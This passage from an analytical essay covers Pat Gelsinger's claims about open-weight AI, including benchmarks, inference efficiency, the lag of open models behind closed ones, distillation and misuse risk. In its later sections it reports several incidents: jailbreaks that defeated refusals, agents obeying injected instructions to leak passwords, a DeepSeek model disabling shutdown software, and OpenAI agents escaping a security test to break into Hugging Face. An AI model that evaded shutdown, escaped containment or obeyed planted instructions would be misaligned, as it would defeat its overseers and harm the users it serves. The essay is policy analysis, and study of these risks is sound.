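Gelsinger had also argued in February 2025 that benchmarks should measure values as well as performance, and Gloo did follow through on this by directing the research for the Flourishing AI Benchmark. *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (2025) introduced the benchmark that July. The paper borrows its definition of flourishing from the researcher Tyler VanderWeele: "a state in which all aspects of a person's life are good."

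The benchmark grades a model's answers on seven dimensions, including relationships, meaning, character, health, financial stability and faith. It combines the seven scores with a geometric mean, which is the seventh root of their product. *Optimising for Flourishing* (2026) explains that this prevents a strong result in one dimension from hiding a weak one in another. A zero on any dimension makes the total zero, and a model with 80 points on six dimensions and 20 on faith gets about 66, compared with 71 under an ordinary average.

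This choice of formula is also a value judgement. A model that gives excellent medical and financial advice but handles religion badly loses more points than it would under an ordinary average. A pastor and an atheist might disagree about whether that larger penalty is right.

The benchmark grades only answers, so Gloo can run it on GPT through an API as well as on R1. A good score for either would show that the model did well by Gloo's standard, but not whether access to the weights contributed. To support Gelsinger's claim about openness, Gloo would need more specific evidence, for example that churches had retrained an open model and raised its score more than they could raise a closed model's with instructions and guardrails.

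### Making inference 10,000 times better

Gelsinger's best-known claim since leaving Intel is about hardware. At Nvidia's GTC conference in March 2025, he said that inference had to become 10,000 times more efficient. Shortly afterwards, he explained on The Six Five Pod's *From Intel to Innovation* that AI could not otherwise spread as widely as the internet. When Ian Cutress asked him about the figure a year later for More Than Moore's *An Interview with Pat Gelsinger (2026)*, Gelsinger said it was "sort of a number that I pulled out", based on a comparison with the energy, computing and cost of search.

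He didn't show the calculation, and for energy it is hard to reproduce. Google reported about 0.3 watt-hours for a search in 2009 and 0.24 watt-hours for a typical text question to its Gemini assistant in 2025. Even if a search now uses only a tenth of the old figure, the Gemini question would use eight times as much energy. On the podcast, Gelsinger cited a suggestion that reasoning models would need 100 times as much computing as earlier ones, which would raise the factor to 800. An ordinary question falls far short of 10,000, though an agent that calls a model many times to finish one task could reach it.

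Gelsinger's 10,000x figure has also stayed the same while inference has become much cheaper. He repeated it at the Ai4 conference in August 2026, and *Pat Gelsinger warns AI compute efficiency must jump 10,000x* (Chen, 2026) reports that he used it again in Taiwan that October. If the target were fixed, the improvement still needed should have shrunk in 19 months. The figure is probably best read as a vivid way of saying that tenfold improvements won't be enough.

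According to Jon Peddie Research, Gelsinger said at Ai4 that the gain would come from combined advances in chips, memory, networking, power systems and data-centre design. Five improvements of a little over six times each do multiply to 10,000, but only if each one reduces the whole cost of an answer. If networking makes up 1 per cent of the cost and gets no cheaper, the other improvements together can't cut the total by more than a factor of 100. A model that needs a tenth of the arithmetic largely avoids this problem, because it also needs less chip time and electricity. DeepSeek's mixture-of-experts design had roughly that effect on training. Gelsinger's target therefore depends on model design as much as on hardware.

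Gelsinger's investments are in hardware. A chip often takes longer to fetch a model's weights from memory than to do the arithmetic. Most leading AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips beside the processor. In the a16z interview, Gelsinger called it "hideous" because it uses a lot of power, is hard to cool, and stores too little for its size. Fractile, in which he invested, and d-Matrix, which Playground has backed, are trying to bring memory and calculation closer together. Another start-up, Nagare Labs, is developing a memory called Z2RAM with Playground. HardverFokusz's *Gelsinger a Z2RAM technológiát támogatja* (2026) explains that it stores charge on the gate of a second transistor instead of in a separate capacitor, which lets manufacturers stack it directly on the processor. Playground has also backed Snowcap, which works on superconducting chips that Gelsinger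 hopes will make inference 1,000 times more energy-efficient.

Jon Peddie Research said that Gelsinger was right about the problem and was "also talking his book". The companies he funds would gain from the spending he recommends whether their customers run open or closed models.

Users of open models pay for little besides running them, so cheaper inference lowers nearly their whole bill. Open weights also let a new chipmaker tune its hardware for a good model without asking the developer. Cutress raised the extreme case of Taalas, which builds a model into a chip's wiring. An outside company can do that only if the model is open or the developer cooperates. Gelsinger said he hadn't followed Taalas.

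### DeepSeek as a "defining moment"

In the More Than Moore interview, Gelsinger still called DeepSeek's release "such a defining moment", but his reason was narrower than the one he gave in January 2025 and did not involve openness. Cutress had asked how one software layer could get the best from many kinds of chip, and mentioned oneAPI. Gelsinger answered that the industry keeps adding layers of abstraction until it suddenly has to collapse them. He said DeepSeek's engineers had collapsed them by learning exactly what the hardware could do and fitting their algorithms to it.

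The answer is also hard to reconcile with his argument at Intel that Python frameworks would free programmers from Nvidia's hardware. If the best engineers gain by bypassing those frameworks and writing code for a particular chip, their employers have a reason to keep buying that chip.

By October 2026 Gelsinger expected the AI chip market to become more concentrated. In an a16z interview about semiconductors and physical constraints, he predicted that only a few of the roughly 100 companies making competing AI processors would survive, partly because each design needs so much capital. He expected OpenAI, Nvidia and Anthropic to pick the winners, since developing chips and software together is so expensive. OpenAI and Anthropic mainly sell closed models, so if he is right, open models will increasingly run on hardware that their closed competitors helped to choose.

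## Open-weight risks and competition with closed laboratories, 2025–2026

In January 2025, Gelsinger expected DeepSeek to help make an increasingly closed field more open. Nearly two years later, the best models are still closed, and the best open ones are a few months behind.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far open models trailed closed ones on 3 December 2026 by counting the days since a public closed model first reached the same score on an index of benchmarks. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, led the open models with 337 points. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and its successor Fable 5.2 scored 368. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

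The gap between open-weight and closed models has no clear trend. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out, about half of R1's 130 days, but Meta's Llama 3.1 had been only 71 days behind in 2024. The research group Epoch AI (2026), which uses its own index, put the average lag since January 2026 at four months, compared with its estimate of about three the previous October.

*How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and puts open models four to six months behind closed ones on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on private ones, which developers cannot see in advance. Developers can train on public questions, or on very similar material, which can raise a model's score without making it much better at anything else.

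By DeepSeek's own figures, its V4 Pro model was about two months behind the leading American models in April 2026, but CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI, found a lag of about eight months. V4 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both scored 96 per cent on a public mathematics competition, but on a private test of rewriting programs in another language, V4 Pro scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 per cent. CAISI's overall scores imply that GPT-5.5 would succeed more than nine times in ten on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time. CAISI has an interest in American success, though it chose its benchmarks before it saw the results.

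All these estimates leave out models that the laboratories have not released, so the real gap is probably larger.

### Cheaper and more widely used

Gelsinger's claim about cost has held up better. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, compares the cost of using pairs of models for security tasks that both always solve. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 a task and V4 Pro $0.28. The difference is smaller at the top of the range, where Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the best open model three index points behind the leading closed model at 60 per cent of the price.

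Part of the saving comes from buying a less capable model, and closed laboratories sell those too. CAISI identified GPT-5.4 mini, a small closed model, as an American model with about V4 Pro's ability and price. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, but its cost ranged from 53 per cent less than GPT-5.4 mini's to 41 per cent more. NIST's earlier *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (2025) found an American model that performed about as well as DeepSeek's best for 35 per cent less.

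Use is harder to measure, because a company that downloads a model does not have to report it. NIST reported that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000 per cent since January 2025, but a single download may serve many customers or none. House Homeland Security Committee investigators (2026) found Chinese open-weight models in wide use across the American economy, and concluded that the United States had no open alternative that matched them on price and performance. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) cites an estimate by the investment firm a16z that, among start-ups that use open models, about 80 per cent depend on Chinese ones.

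Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, claim that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work. That claim is too sweeping, but they are probably right that the bigger change came in mid-2026. They judge that Kimi K3 and the Chinese company Z.ai's GLM-5.3 can do many of the coding tasks that took Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion.

That revenue figure is also the best evidence against displacement, because Anthropic reached it with closed models while cheap open ones were spreading. Closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI shared the top of Epoch's index in October 2026, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). Some AI users now find an open model good enough, as Sun's customers did with Linux. One commenter on "How far behind are open models?" has access to Opus 4.6 but sometimes prefers a small open Qwen model, because its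 limits force the user to keep understanding the code. But enough customers still pay for the best model to keep the leading laboratories growing.

### How much open models owe to closed ones

Distillation, in which a developer trains its own model to imitate a stronger model's answers to a large number of questions, further complicates the comparison. DeepSeek openly used its own R1 this way to make smaller reasoning models. The dispute is over developers who distill a competitor's closed model, which OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict.

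On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). In talks that July, Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The House investigators agreed with the official and wrote that much of China's "apparent progress" rests on capabilities extracted from American models.

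The size of the lag doesn't show whether a developer is copying each new American model, because one working independently with fewer chips would also stay a few months behind. The engineering that Gelsinger praised is some evidence of independent work. Distillation transfers a model's abilities more readily than its efficiency, since the model's answers don't reveal how to shrink its cache or route tokens between experts.

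Distillation may also transfer some abilities better than others. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a reason for Kimi K3's weakness on the hardest hacking tasks. This would make sense if the American models refused to demonstrate those tasks, since Kimi K3 would then have no examples to learn from.

If the US official is right, open models can undercut the closed laboratories but would struggle to replace them, because open models need the closed models' outputs for training. Linux was different in that it didn't depend on new work from Sun every few months.

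### What a developer gives up by releasing weights

The main argument against releasing the weights of very capable models is that the developer loses most of its controls against misuse. A closed developer can train the model to refuse harmful requests, screen requests and answers with separate programs, monitor accounts and ban suspicious ones, and withdraw the model if these measures fail. Once the weights are public, anyone can run the model on a private machine, where the developer can't monitor or block its use. Only the refusal training stays with the weights, and users can often undo it with a little further training. If someone later discovers a dangerous ability, the developer can stop distributing the weights but can't delete existing copies. UK AISI therefore calls the risk of misuse "persistent and irreversible" in an article that also lists the benefits of open weights.

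How much this matters depends on what the model can do, and the best recent measurements come from computer security. When UK AISI tested V4 Pro, the model occasionally refused a task, and the testers got past the refusals by asking again. UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3 together in July 2026, shortly before Moonshot released the weights. According to their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

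One test simulated a company network of about 20 machines, where an expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete a 32-step attack. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished the attack in one of ten attempts. The best American models, with their safeguards switched off, averaged 28.5 steps. Nobody was defending the network, so the result applies more to small and badly protected companies than to banks. In another test, the models tried to exploit 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code. Kimi K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, while the best closed models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

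*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (2026) takes this as a sign that the alarm may exceed the threat, but later research soon undercut that reassurance. Firefox's developers publish security fixes in the browser's open code before the corrected version reaches users, and an attacker can study a fix to find the hole it closes. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports, researchers had GLM-5.3 turn such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each, that required only one click from the victim. Z.ai had delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights because of the cybersecurity risk, and it conceded that it could not control what people did with them afterwards, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported.

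UK AISI treats open-weight models' lag behind closed models as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. It measured a gap of four to seven months on security tasks, down from six to ten in 2025. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026), finds a gap of six to seven months for GLM-5.3. If open models caught up completely, as Gelsinger's "Open Wins" implies they should, defenders would lose this preparation time.

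### Making a model safer before release

A developer can at least test how dangerous an attacker could make a model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes such a test of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss before its release in August 2025. The researchers trained the model further to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. The altered model still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its threshold for high risk, but it was slightly better at biology than existing open models.

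This method measures the risk a model adds compared with what people can already get. It is a sensible standard for a single release, since withholding a model does little good if an equally dangerous one is free to download. It is weaker over many releases, because each developer can show that its model adds only a little risk to the previous one, and ten such steps may add up to an ability that nobody would have released in a single step.

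Developers can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by filtering its training data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text relevant to biological weapons from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of such text, and their other abilities did not suffer. They could still use the information when it appeared in the prompt, so giving a model a search tool may defeat the filter. Filtering is also less promising for hacking than for biology, because finding flaws in software takes much the same knowledge as writing good software.

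In the 2025 evaluation, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests when NIST used a common jailbreaking technique, against 8 per cent for the American reference models. This matters little to a determined criminal, who can remove the refusals anyway. Another weakness endangers honest users, and should worry a company that lets an agent built on the model read its email. Such agents were 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to obey malicious instructions planted in the material they read, for example by sending a user's passwords to an attacker.

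These were faults of particular models, and openness doesn't make them inevitable. DeepSeek's newer work is better, though AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that its latest model could still disable software meant to shut it down. DeepSeek has since commissioned an outside evaluation, Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), and had no veto over its findings.

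### The industry's reply

On 24 July 2026, 25 companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and Hugging Face, published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The letter came four days after reports that the Trump administration was reviving a push to ban Chinese models, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* noted. Google and OpenAI joined within days, but Anthropic did not, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) put the number of signatories at 235 by 2 August.

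The signatories concede that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue that attackers will have advanced AI in any case, so defenders need models of similar strength. They also argue that open models let outside researchers examine them and find their weaknesses, let customers keep their data on their own machines, and keep society from depending on a few closed systems that may fail or be breached.

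An incident that summer supports the signatories, because the danger came from a closed laboratory and an open model helped to deal with it. OpenAI's agents escaped from a security test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. When Hugging Face investigated, the guardrails on leading American models blocked its requests for help, so it used the open GLM-5.2. Closed developers could give trusted defenders less restricted access, but they would then decide who counts as a defender, and the signatories object to that kind of dependence.

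The defensive argument is still incomplete, because attackers and defenders don't gain equally from the same model. An attacker needs only one working flaw, while a defender has to find the flaws, fix them and get the fixes to every user. The Firefox experiment exploited the delay in that last step. Better models speed up finding and fixing flaws more than they speed up software updates at places like hospitals.

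The companies in this debate have commercial interests at stake. International Business Times' *Nvidia Unveils New Open-Source AI Model* (2026) reports that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, expects free AI to increase demand for chips. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned three weeks after the letter that open models with strong hacking skills would "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI had signed the letter, but such models compete with its own.

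### Why a patch does not work on weights

The letter opens with the open-source pioneers of the 1980s, much as Gelsinger's argument starts with Linux and USB. Fixes to open-source code work because the people running the faulty program are the ones it could harm, so they want the new version.

When a model can help someone attack others, the person running it may be the attacker. A developer can publish a safer version, and honest users may install it, but the attacker will keep the old one. More inspection may reveal the dangerous ability sooner, to defenders and attackers alike, but it doesn't remove that ability from existing copies.

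Attack tools are a closer precedent for open-weight models than Linux is. Metasploit, an open-source program for breaking into computers, has been available for two decades. Security teams use it to test their own networks, and the security profession largely accepts that criminals use it too. But Metasploit mostly packages known attacks and requires some skill, so a model that can find new attacks and carry them out for unskilled users may pose a greater risk.

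### Policy, and what Gelsinger has said

Governments have not settled on a policy. Mozilla reported in September 2026 that Washington had debated banning open models and decided against it. The House investigators recommend building an American alternative, finding out where Chinese models are running and punishing illicit extraction. Chatham House advises Britain not to follow any American restrictions, because a ban would do the most harm to firms that can't afford the largest laboratories' fees.

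China may also restrict the supply. In October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. Even under stricter rules, a company that has downloaded Kimi K3 would keep it, because downloaded weights can't be recalled, which is also why misuse is hard to stop.

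Gelsinger has made several of the letter's points, including those about cost, competition, local control and outside inspection. His clearest remarks on regulation concern chips. In a conversation for the Council on Foreign Relations' *Series on Emerging Technology, U.S. Foreign Policy, and World Order* (2024), while he was still running Intel, he said he wanted to export as much as possible to China, which he put at about a quarter of the world chip market. He accepted national security limits if they were narrow, a "small garden, high fence", and if Europe and Japan applied them too. Such limits can work for chips because governments can stop shipments and few countries make the most advanced chips. He did not discuss whether the limits should cover any AI models.

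He also did not discuss the misuse of AI in that conversation. He later welcomed R1 for reasons of cost, ingenuity and trust, which don't address the argument that a developer cannot take back a dangerous model.
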